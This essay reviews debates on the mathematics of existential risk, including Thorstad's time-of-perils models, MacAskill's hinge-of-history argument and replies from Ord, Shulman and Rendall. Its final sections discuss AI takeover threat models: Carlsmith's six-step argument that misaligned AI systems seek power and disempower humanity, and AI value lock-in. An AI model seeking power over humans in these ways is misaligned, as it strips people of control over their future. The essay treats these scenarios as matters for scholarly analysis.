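Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, that the chance of extinction in any century is *r*, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. Call the expected value of the whole future *V*. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − *r*. If it does, it gains *v* and then faces a future exactly as good as the one it faced before, because the risk never changes. So

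*V* = (1 − *r*) × (*v* + *V*), which gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20% the future is worth four centuries like this one, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of getting through the century by *f* × *r*. Getting through is worth *v* + *V*, which equals *v* ÷ *r*. So

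Value of the action = (*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, because a higher risk also means a shorter expected future to protect. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth this century adds two percentage points to the chance of survival. Survival is worth five centuries, so the action is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2%, the same cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the action is again worth a tenth of a century. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century.

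If one century is worth ten billion lives, and a billion dollars given to ordinary charities saves 200,000, then a billion dollars spent on existential risk would do as much good by cutting this century's risk by one part in 50,000. Thorstad accepts that such work could be quite valuable, but the model rules out the claim that it is trillions of times as valuable as every other cause.

Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so he also considers an action that removes a fixed amount of risk, *d*. This is worth *d* × *v* ÷ *r*, which is worse for the pessimist because the value falls as the risk rises. Taking a tenth of a percentage point off the risk is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.5% of a century if it is 20%.

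The same formula covers work on a single danger such as AI. Ord attributes about 10 percentage points of his one-in-six total risk to AI. If the total stayed at one in six in every later century, removing all of this century's AI risk would be worth 0.1 ÷ (1/6), or 0.6 of a century. If the AI risk were 0.5% and the other risks were unchanged, removing this century's share would be worth only 0.07 of a century. The paradox therefore applies to the total risk, and doubts about AI in particular, like Garfinkel's, still weaken the case for working on AI instead of, say, pandemics.

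### When later centuries are worth more

Future centuries may have more people, who live longer and better lives. Suppose that value grows in a straight line, so that the second century is worth 2*v*, the third 3*v*, and so on. Getting through this century is then worth

*v* + 2*v*(1 − *r*) + 3*v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v* ÷ *r*²

Multiplying that value by *f* × *r*, the amount the action adds to the chance of survival, gives *f* × *v* ÷ *r*. Growth makes the action worth more at every level of risk, but a higher risk now lowers the action's value, whereas without growth the risk cancelled out. Faster growth widens the gap in value between low and high risk. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one.

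| How value grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 50 |
| Quadratic (the tenth century is worth 100*v*) | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| Cubic (the tenth century is worth 1,000*v*) | 60.5 | 75 million |

Thorstad concludes that neither optimistic assumptions about growth nor longer-lasting reductions in risk help the pessimist much. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century to come would be worth five-ninths of a century, and even cutting it by nine-tenths in every century would be worth only 45 centuries.

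Exponential growth is a harder case for Thorstad's argument. If value grows by more than 25% a century (less than a quarter of one per cent a year), it more than offsets a 20% risk per century, and the expected value of the future becomes infinite. Thorstad replies that no economist expects exponential growth to last forever. If income per person kept rising at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

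That is a good reply to endless growth, but a burst of growth followed by a plateau would be enough to make the action very valuable. Suppose that after ten centuries humanity has spread so far that each century is worth a billion times as much as this one, and the value stays level from then on. Even at a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of lasting that long, and the action is worth about 100 million times *f* × *v*. A forum reader suggested a model of this kind, and Thorstad said he hadn't considered it and invited the reader to work it out. He thinks rapid expansion into space is unlikely, because demographers expect the population to shrink. So his result depends on that prediction as well as on the level of risk.

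### A danger that passes

The pessimist's best escape, Thorstad argues, is to expect the danger to end. He borrows a name for this idea from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote of a "time of perils" in which a civilisation acquires the means to destroy itself before it learns to control them. Suppose that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, counting this one, and then falls permanently to a much lower level, *q*. (Thorstad writes *r* with a subscript *l* for the later risk.)

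The action again adds *f* × *r* to the chance of getting through this century. Getting through now brings two benefits. One is the expected value of the perilous centuries, *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] ÷ *r*. The other is a chance of reaching safety, which requires surviving the remaining *N* − 1 perilous centuries. The safe future is worth *v*(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*, by the same reasoning as in the simple model. Multiplying everything by *f* × *r* gives

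Value of the action = *f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × *v* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

The first term is at most *f* × *v*, so any astronomical value must come from the second. The table gives the total as a multiple of *f* × *v*, assuming a 20% risk during the perils.

| Length of the perils | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
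| 2 centuries | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 10 centuries | 3.6 | 28 | 269 |
| 50 centuries | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*High risk, low reward* contains two slips. It presents the formula as the value of the world, where the working paper correctly has the value of the action. Its text also gives 160 centuries as the value of a 10% cut when the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%. Thorstad's own table gives 16 for that case, and 160 only when the later risk is 0.01%.

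So the perils must be short and the later risk must be very low. Thorstad illustrates why length matters with someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, that person has a 64% chance of a long life and should spend heavily on surviving. If it lasts a year, the chance of surviving is less than one in 10³⁵, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time that is left. Reducing the risk per century from 20% to 0.01% would also mean making each century 2,000 times safer, and Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this.

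A short time of perils also removes the paradox. If the danger lasts only this century, the action is worth roughly *f* × *r* times the value of the safe future, so a higher risk makes it worth more, as common sense suggests. In general the second term grows with *r* until *r* reaches 1 ÷ *N*. If the perils last two centuries, a higher risk strengthens the case for action up to a risk of 50%, and if they last ten, up to 10%. Pessimists who expect the danger to end within a century or two can therefore still prioritise reducing it, provided the future afterwards is as safe as they expect.

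### Errors in published estimates

Thorstad applied similar reasoning to well-known calculations by other writers in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (*Ethics*, 2024). He had worked through the details in a GPI working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023).

The earliest argument Thorstad criticizes is Bostrom's from 2013. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives. He inferred that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad objects that this treats the risk over the whole billion years as a single number that people today can reduce, which he calls mistaking cumulative risk for period risk. He points out that people now have some influence over the risk in nearby centuries and very little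 over the rest. For humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of surviving all ten million centuries, the risk per century must be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million), roughly 100,000 times lower than the pessimist's 20%.

Replying on the EA Forum to *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord agreed that lasting a billion years requires a very low risk, but said that the action Bostrom describes needn't bring that about. There only has to be some chance, perhaps one in a million, that the risk will fall that far for other reasons. The family of sea creatures that includes the nautilus has lasted 500 million years, so such low risks do occur. Ord is right that one action needn't make every later century safe, but Bostrom's figure does shrink in proportion to the chance that something else will. If that chance is one in a million,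 taking a millionth of a percentage point off this century's risk saves about a hundred lives in expectation rather than a hundred million. If it is one in ten, the figure is ten million. Ord thought the chance was much higher than one in a million.

Thorstad's second complaint is that many estimates ignore background risk, meaning the risk from every danger except the one under discussion. His main example is a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie on biological catastrophes. They imagined spending $250 billion to lower the risk of such catastrophes by 1%, and assumed that without one, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% a century, each year of life saved costs 12.5 cents.

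Thorstad recalculates this with a total risk of 20% per century. The expected future then shrinks from ten thousand centuries to a few, and the price of a year of life rises to $50. He also assumes that the spending lowers the biological risk only in this century, from 2% to 1.98%, which adds 0.0002 to the chance of survival. Survival is worth five centuries, each with 10¹² years of human life, so the spending buys a billion years of life at $250 each. He estimates that the best global health charities can buy a year of life for about $100. Together, the two changes make the price 2,000 times higher and make biosecurity a worse buy than global health. With a total risk of 1% and a biological risk of 0.5%, however, the price is $50 and biosecurity is again the better buy.

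In a footnote, Thorstad adds that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk and the length of the future separately and then multiplied them, although a riskier future is also likely to be shorter. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. One has a 10% risk and lasts ten more centuries, and the other has a 0.1% risk and lasts a thousand. Risk times length is 1 in both worlds, but the average risk times the average length is about 25. Ord found this point more intriguing than the rest of the paper and wished Thorstad had developed it.

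The third complaint concerns population. MacAskill has invited readers to picture one stick figure for every ten billion people, with about ten figures in the past and five million to come. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then fall. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, or two to three stick figures.

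Even if humanity settles space, the case for reducing extinction risk is weaker if settlement is slow. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled humanity spreading through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. He found that reducing extinction risk beats an ordinary health programme if the risk per century is below about 1.34%. Thorstad supposes instead that each colony needs a thousand years to mature before it sends out settlers, which lowers the threshold to about 0.145%.

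Ord thought that allowing for permanent population decline would hardly change the expected number of future people. This is arithmetically correct unless one is nearly certain of decline. With a 90% chance of 30 billion more people and a 10% chance of MacAskill's five million stick figures, the expected number is still half a million figures. He suggested that it would be better to criticize expected value itself, since so much of it comes from unlikely but enormous futures.

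Ord also disliked the word "mistakes" in Thorstad's title, which he found a bit insulting to his peers. He thought Thorstad had found no errors in anyone's moral mathematics, only assumptions they should have stated more openly. This seems right about background risk and population, where the dispute is over predictions. The complaint about cumulative risk is closer to a charge of error, because Bostrom doesn't say that his "conservative" scenario assumes a very low level of risk.

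### What pessimists believe about later centuries

The estimates Thorstad uses to illustrate pessimism are all about the near future. Ord's one in six covers the next hundred years, and participants in a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for the risk of extinction by 2100. But the simple model applies the same 20% risk to every century that follows, which neither Ord nor the participants had claimed.

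When Thorstad adapted the working paper for the forum, he defined pessimism as the view that risk *per century* is very high. A reader complained that Ord and the others probably don't believe this, and Thorstad conceded that the wording was misleading. He said he had tried defining pessimism as a claim about this century alone, but then had to mention the assumption of constant risk so often that readers saw his conclusion coming. *High risk, low reward* nonetheless defines it as a claim about this century. On that definition, the argument shows only that pessimists also need to believe in a time of perils, which many of them already do. Ord was surprised that Thorstad cited *The Precipice* as endorsing a time of perils without mentioning that the book also makes the point about high risk. Ord had noted there that people who think the risk is low usually treat this as a reason not to work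 on it.

Another objection is that nobody knows what the later risk will be, and using a single average risk underestimates the expected value of the future. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. The future is then worth either 4 or 9,999 centuries, so its expected value is about 5,000 centuries. At a known risk of 10%, which is about the average of the two, it would be worth only nine. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the forum, makes a related point by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

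This kind of uncertainty makes the future more valuable, but on the simple model it doesn't make the action more valuable. A cut of *f* is worth *f* × *v* in both worlds, because the dangerous world has little future to protect and the safe world has hardly any risk to remove. Astronomical value requires a world that is dangerous now and safe later, so the case for it depends on how likely that combination is.

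The chance needn't be large. If there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and otherwise it stays at 20% forever, the action is worth about 21 times *f* × *v*. Thorstad accepts that even a one-in-a-million chance can be enough on many assumptions. But he asked forum readers to consider a chance of one in 100,000, which would divide the longtermist's total by 100,000 before any other doubts were counted. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) starts with a total so large, perhaps 10⁵² future people, that dividing it by 100,000 or even 10 billion would hardly matter. Which of them is right depends on how much the later centuries are worth. At a chance of one in 100,000, the safe future adds only 0.02 times *f* × *v* if each later century is worth the same as this one, but 20 million times *f* × *v* if each is worth a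 billion times as much.

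## Whether the present is a special time

Under Thorstad's formulas, reducing existential risk has astronomical value only if humanity is in great danger now and will soon be very safe. That would make the present a rare moment in history. In a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill had already asked how likely anyone is to live at such a moment. He turned the post into a paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), which came out in 2022 in a book on the legacy of the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit.

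Parfit had written that we live during "the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. He gave almost no argument for this. MacAskill knew of two views that might support it. One is the time of perils, and the other, which he calls value lock-in, is that somebody will soon invent a technology that lets its owners, or the technology itself, fix the values that govern the whole future. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence is the best-known version of value lock-in. Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on existential risk, suggested a more general one, in which the pivotal moment comes when people learn to engineer the motives of the next generation through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing.

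### Influence as a return on resources

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen notes that this measure connects a claim about history to the practical question of when to spend.

On this definition, knowledge matters as much as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer might have been able to change the human future, but he couldn't have known how, so he doesn't count as influential. Suppose that donors today have a 60% chance of picking the right project, which would do one unit of good, and that donors in a later century will have an 80% chance. Passing the money on to the later donors raises the expected good from 0.6 to 0.8, even if their century is no more dramatic than ours.

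As MacAskill states it, the hinge claim is that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. In 2019, he had the impression that many longtermists he knew would give more than a 30% chance that this is the most influential century.

### The case for a tiny prior

MacAskill starts with the prior, the probability that a claim deserves before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. He thinks people should reason as if they were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. By the same reasoning, someone who knows only that they live in Scotland should put their chance of being among its hundred funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

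If humanity settles even a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The chance that a random one of them is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in a hundred million. In the forum post, MacAskill had used centuries instead of people, giving each century a 1 in *n* chance of being the most influential if civilisation lasts *n* centuries. For a million centuries, that is one in a million. Because later centuries probably matter less, he also tried spreading the probability over only the first tenth of them, which gives 1 in 100,000.

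A claim with a tiny prior can still be reasonable to believe. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet people rightly believe their eyes when they see it. But if the cards came out in perfect order, from two to ace in each suit, an observer should suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is "fishy" in this way. If someone's reasoning leads them to conclude that they live at the most important moment ever, they have more likely made a mistake than reached a true conclusion.

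MacAskill suggests two reasons people might wrongly think they live at a special time. First, they notice what is happening around them more easily than what happened long ago or hasn't happened yet. Li Si, a minister of the Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Second, people who want the world to take extinction more seriously, among whom MacAskill counts himself, have a motive to overstate the danger. He adds that people once thought bicycles and trains far more dangerous than they turned out to be, though he admits these are only anecdotes.

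He then asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overcome the prior. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. MacAskill thinks informal arguments about AI or engineered viruses can't be that strong, because they don't rest on data or on a well-understood mechanism.

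A more generous calculation in the post assumes that people at the real hinge would certainly see signs of it, and that people in one ordinary century out of a hundred would see equally convincing signs. The Bayes factor is then 100, which raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill thought people might have seen such signs during the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars.

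MacAskill put his own credence that we are living at the hinge of history between 0.1% and 1%, after allowing for general facts such as humanity being young, confined to one planet and growing unusually fast. He called this range "very made-up and very unstable". His later paper concludes only that the claim is quite unlikely. Ben Snodin wrote in *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* that it was a shame MacAskill had left out the numbers.

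### Priors that favour early times

In the comments on the post, Ord objected mainly to the prior, though he agreed that the evidence probably couldn't overcome one so low. He thought that when a range of times extends indefinitely in one direction, the probability should decrease with distance instead of being spread evenly up to an arbitrary end. He also thought early centuries should get more probability, because a catastrophe or a lock-in can happen only if neither has happened before.

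Shulman had drawn MacAskill's attention to a passage by C. S. Lewis that gives another reason to favour early times. Lewis argued that each generation has power over its successors, so the last people on Earth, with hardly any successors, will have the least power over the future. But he imagined the most powerful generation living in the hundredth century AD. His reasoning favours early centuries over very late ones without singling out ours.

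To see how much the choice matters, suppose that a decisive event can happen only once and has the same unknown chance in every century. Before looking at any history, treat every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability that the event falls in century *k* is then

1 ÷ (*k* × (*k* + 1))

which is a half for the first century, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. After *m* centuries without the event, the probability that it comes in the next one is 1 ÷ (*m* + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. It doesn't depend on how long the future is. Civilisation is about 60 centuries old and *Homo sapiens* about 3,000.

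| Prior | Chance that this is the century | Chance after evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Uniform over the first 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Favours early times, counted from the origin of the species | 1 in 3,002 | 3.2% |
| Favours early times, counted from the first civilisations | 1 in 62 | 62% |

The same evidence leaves the claim almost certainly false on the first row and probably true on the last. But Laplace's rule is no more neutral than MacAskill's uniform prior. Its answer changes about fiftyfold if the starting point moves from the first civilisations to the first humans. It also assumes a constant chance, which surely doesn't hold, since nobody in ancient Egypt had the means to end humanity. The uniform prior, meanwhile, makes it surprising that people live so early in humanity's history,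 which most longtermists already accept. If humanity will last a million centuries, a random draw has only a 0.3% chance of landing in the first 3,000, where people are now. Since the choice of prior can settle the question either way, both sides need to say more about how and when a decisive event would happen.

Greg Lewis, another commenter, raised a stronger objection to the practical conclusion. Donors can't send money to the past or, realistically, a million years ahead, so they need only compare the present with the times their money can reach. On a uniform prior over the next ten centuries, this one has a 1 in 10 chance of being the most influential, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 9 would raise that to 1 in 2.

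MacAskill accepted that this is the question that matters for action. He replied that humanity's youth, its confinement to one planet and its rapid growth are reasons to think that any of the next few centuries is important, so they don't favour the present one. That is a good answer about those general facts, but the AI argument favours particular decades. If someone builds a superintelligence by 2060, money that arrives in 2200 will be too late to affect it.

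### Spending now or saving

Money invested at 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return is one percentage point above the world economy's growth rate, the fund's share of the economy grows about sevenfold over the same period. A longtermist loses almost nothing by waiting two centuries out of billions of years, so MacAskill sees a strong presumption in favour of investing. He counts persuading more people to share one's aims as investing.

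The sevenfold figure is the more useful one, since a richer world will probably spend more on its own safety. It should be discounted for the chance that nobody survives to spend the money. At Ord's risk of one in six per century, humanity has a 69% chance of lasting two centuries, which reduces the gain to about fivefold. Waiting is better unless a given share of the world's wealth can do more than five times as much good now as it could in 200 years. Mismanagement, confiscation or trustees with different values would lower that threshold further.

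MacAskill has a second argument for waiting, which doesn't depend on priors. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and in witches who summoned storms. He knew nothing of the risk from asteroids and could have done nothing about it. Most longtermists would want him to pass his money on to people today. They would want much the same of someone in 1990, before many people had heard of risks from AI. If growing knowledge has kept improving the opportunities to do good, people in 2200 should have better opportunities than people now.

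Later generations may not share the values of earlier ones. Victorians who wanted to advance Victorian morality, for example, would have been wrong to leave the job to us. This worries MacAskill less than it would someone who thinks values are only preferences, because he thinks there are moral truths for later generations to discover.

But if AI settles the future this century, the greater knowledge of people in 2200 will come too late to affect it. The trend since 1600 can't show whether that will happen, because no earlier generation could have built anything that would take the decision away from its descendants. So the second argument is persuasive only to people who already doubt the lock-in view. MacAskill didn't claim that longtermists should stop working on present dangers. He thought even someone with 0.1% credence in the hinge claim might want to put significant resources into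 whatever would be best if it were true, and his later work has been about preparing for an intelligence explosion.

### Wisdom

Thorstad asks why existential risk would fall. Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented destructive technologies. Future technologies will be more powerful still, so one might expect the risk to keep rising, and anyone who expects a steep fall needs to explain it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines three explanations.

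Sagan and Ord both say that humanity has become powerful without becoming wise, and hope that wisdom will catch up. Ord treats humanity as a single agent, now in its infancy, that may acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if individual people don't change much. Thorstad objects that neither writer explains why wisdom would catch up or how it would reduce the risk by so much. He tests two of the virtues.

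The government of a united world would consider everyone's safety, whereas governments now consider mainly that of their own citizens. But for a country with 5% of the world's population, unity would multiply the number of people considered by only twenty, and for India and China, which each have over 15%, by less than seven. Even if unity made the risk twenty times smaller, a 20% risk per century would fall only to 1%, which is still far too high for the longtermist's purposes. More patient institutions, such as citizens' assemblies that speak for future generations, have drawn more attention to climate change, but Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

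His calculation about unity leaves out that a country building dangerous weapons because it fears a rival has a reason to stop once the rival is gone, which could reduce the risk by much more than a factor of twenty. But nobody has given a convincing account of how the world's powers would unite within a century or two, so this is more a gap in his reply than support for Ord.

### Wealth

The explanation Thorstad takes most seriously comes from a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Some economists think pollution follows a Kuznets curve, rising as a poor country industrialises and falling once it is rich. As people get richer, they gain less from another purchase and have more to lose from a ruined environment. Aschenbrenner applies the same idea to existential risk.

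In his model, some workers make consumer goods and the rest work on safety. Each group's output depends on its size and on the technology it uses:

*C* = *A*^α × (consumption workers)

*H* = *B*^α × (safety workers)

Here *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety, and *A* and *B* are the levels of technology in the two sectors. The constant α determines how much technology adds. Existential risk is then

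Risk = constant × *C*^ε ÷ *H*^β

where ε determines how strongly consumption raises the risk and β how strongly safety work lowers it. Suppose both are 1 and society moves from having 1% of its workers in safety to having 10%. Safety output goes up tenfold, consumption falls by about 9%, and the risk falls to an eleventh of what it was. Research then improves safety technology as well, and Aschenbrenner proves that under a range of assumptions the best allocation of workers and researchers drives the risk exponentially towards zero. Humanity then has a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

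Thorstad objects that the model attributes risk to the wrong cause, consumption. Consumption drives climate change, but pessimists worry mostly about AI and engineered diseases, which come from advances in technology. The model could be rewritten so that *A* and *B* raise the risk directly, but Aschenbrenner's theorems are about consumption and may not carry over. Safety research can also be dangerous. A machine that deflects asteroids could be used to direct one at the Earth, and some leading pessimists, including Ord, think that developing such a machine would be a bad idea.

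He also objects that the model describes the best allocation, not the one people are likely to choose. Safety from extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it, and politicians who face elections in a few years have little reason to spend money on the distant future. Pessimists themselves complain that the world spends almost nothing on existential risk.

These are strong objections to relying on the theorem, but they don't refute the simpler idea that richer people will pay more for safety, whatever the source of the danger. In a forum discussion of his argument, Thorstad noted that Aschenbrenner assumes, without showing, that safety work reduces risk fast enough. Whether it does for AI or engineered diseases is an empirical question that can't be answered with a growth model.

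### Space

One argument for settling other planets is that no single disaster could then kill everyone. Thorstad agrees that this would protect against natural disasters, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next hundred years at only 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at one in six. Removing the natural risk would lower the total from 16.67% to 16.66%. Climate change, which a colony would also survive, adds only about one in a thousand. Most of the risk in Ord's estimates comes from AI and engineered diseases, and Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine that had taken over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

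Settlements around other stars would be better protected, because even a signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, but they may take many millennia to build. If the risk stayed at 20% per century for 20 centuries and then fell to 0.01%, a cut in this century's risk would be worth only about 30 times what it would be worth if the risk stayed at 20% forever. If the risk fell after a single century, the multiple would be 2,000.

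Some forum readers expected space settlement to go much faster. One suggested that the number of self-sustaining colonies might double every century, starting with Mars and the asteroids. The same reader thought Mars would be less vulnerable to a virus than Thorstad allowed, because the colonists would live behind airlocks and monitor their air.

Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) challenged Thorstad on this point. Rendall shares much of the pessimism, and writes that without a real game-changer "in the long run we're stuffed", but he thinks space settlement could be the game-changer. Humans, like other species, seem more likely to survive if they are widely spread. Even if a disaster left only a minority of settlements, isolated or with little technology, their descendants could still have a very long future. Rendall grants that settling space could create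 dangers of its own, and his view depends largely on whether anyone could build a weapon that destroys settlements across interstellar distances.

Whether Rendall is right depends on how independent disasters on different worlds are. If ten colonies each had a separate 20% chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. But if there were also a 1% chance per century of something that could reach all of them, such as a hostile AI, that risk would stay at about 1% however many colonies there were. Another reader went further than Thorstad and argued that settlement makes extinction more likely, since each new civilisation might build the ultimate weapon.

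Rendall's argument works best for the distant future, once settlements are light years apart. It therefore doesn't refute Thorstad's claim that settling Mars won't end the danger quickly, though Rendall shows that a very long future can be more probable than it would be if the risk stayed constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, which Rendall posted a week later, argues more broadly against using the risk of extinction as a reason to discount the future.

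### If AI ends the danger

Thorstad left one explanation out of his paper. In a footnote he mentions that AI might end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk, but he says the question is too large to address there. On the forum he said that if the other explanations fail, it matters even more whether this one succeeds.

In a 2022 comment reproduced on the EA Forum's *Time of perils* page, Shulman argued that if civilisation survives, the risk of extinction will probably approach zero within a few centuries. He gave seven reasons. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation will stop diseases, and countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to survive the nuclear winter that follows. Local production will make economies easier to rebuild,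 and space settlement will prevent a local disaster from reaching everyone. Aligned AI will block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce the same treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

The first five reasons concern known dangers. Thorstad had pointed out that people will go on inventing destructive technologies and electing reckless leaders, so the risk might fall for a while and then rise again. Only the last two reasons address this, and both rely on AI. One reader of Thorstad's post thought that people might in principle build equally stable institutions from human beings alone, by organising them in new ways, but admitted that this is far beyond anyone's present ability.

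An AI guardian that lasts for billions of years is a lot to expect. Another reader pointed out that the AI would have to keep good values for millions of years and cooperate with the AIs of distant colonies, which might have different values. It would also be an example of the lock-in that MacAskill describes. If its makers gave it bad values, or just the prejudices of their own century, nobody could correct them, and that would be an existential catastrophe even if the AI kept humanity safe permanently.

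Shulman argues that even a 50% chance of reaching a stable, safe state makes the expected future very long, and that Thorstad needs to be more than 99% certain that such a state won't be reached. By Thorstad's own formula, if there is a 50% chance that the risk falls from 20% to 0.01% after this century, reducing the present risk is worth about 1,000 times as much as it would be if the risk stayed at 20% forever.

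Relying on AI in this way makes the case for AI safety depend on some, but not all, of the claims that Thorstad disputes elsewhere. Bostrom's single controlling entity gets its power from a decisive lead, which depends on something close to an intelligence explosion. Shulman's AI police don't require an explosion and could belong to more than one project, but they do require AI far more capable than today's, soon enough to end the danger within a century or two.

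Anyone who fears an AI catastrophe already believes most of what is needed to think the present is a special time. As one reader put it to Thorstad, an AI able to kill people on several planets would, if aligned, also be able to protect them. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that such an AI arrives this century, and that it would be equally likely to kill everyone or to reduce the risk of extinction to 0.01% per century. Cutting the chance of the bad outcome by a tenth would then add an expected 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000, or five, centuries of human survival. If the AI spared humanity but left the other dangers at 20% per century, the same cut would add only 0.0025 of a century.

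Low credence in powerful AI doesn't by itself defeat the case for working on AI safety. The weak point is the assumption that an AI able to destroy humanity could also keep it safe. An AI would need to succeed only once to destroy humanity, but it would have to succeed in every century, against every new technology, to protect it. A system could well be capable of the first but not the second. In that case, AI safety work would still save a great many lives, but not an astronomical number.

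People who work on pandemics or nuclear war may think the danger from AI is small, but AI is still their best reason to expect a safe future. Thorstad's doubts about self-improving machines could therefore weaken the longtermist case for their work as well as for AI safety.

### A bet on the odds

Thorstad had given his forum readers the 1 in 100,000 chance of a time of perils as an illustration, but he also said that without an argument for the hypothesis, even 1 in a million might be too high. Quantities in nature don't usually rise sharply, then fall almost to nothing and stay there forever.

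One reader thought this made the hypothesis sound stranger than its rivals. Humanity's long survival suggests that the risk was low in the past. If it is high now, it will either stay high or fall again, and neither is obviously more natural. Another replied that if large changes are rare, the present level is likely to persist, and that Thorstad doubts only the version in which the risk falls soon and very far. The first reader conceded that priors alone might justify 90% to 99.9% confidence against that version, but not 99.999%.

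A commenter who considered the 1 in 100,000 figure badly miscalibrated offered Thorstad a bet. Thorstad would lose $2,000 if he came to think the time of perils more likely than not within ten years, and win $1 otherwise. Someone who gives a claim a 1 in 100,000 chance should expect at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever giving it 50%, because his present estimate should equal the average of the estimates he might later hold. If Thorstad believed the figure, fair odds were therefore at least 50,000 to 1, and the commenter's odds were at least 25 times better for him than that.

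Another reader objected that Thorstad might change his mind because the people around him did, which would be weak evidence about whether the hypothesis is true. The commenter replied that when facts are slow to arrive, an author disowning their own theory is among the better evidence available. The commenter added that, ideally, their estates would settle the bet in about a million years.

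## Power-seeking AI: the critics on the argument that replaced the classic one

Thorstad regards the singularity hypothesis as one of two central arguments for existential risk from AI. The other is that capable AI systems will seek power and end up taking it from people, which could happen without an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, developed a leading version of this argument in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first released in April 2021.

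### Six steps to catastrophe

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, though not necessarily at everything. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power would affect those plans.

He thought six things might all happen by 2070. The figure after each is the probability he gave it, assuming the earlier ones happen.

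1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

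The product of the six figures is 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He said he mainly wanted to lay out the arguments so that people could debate them productively, not to defend a particular number.

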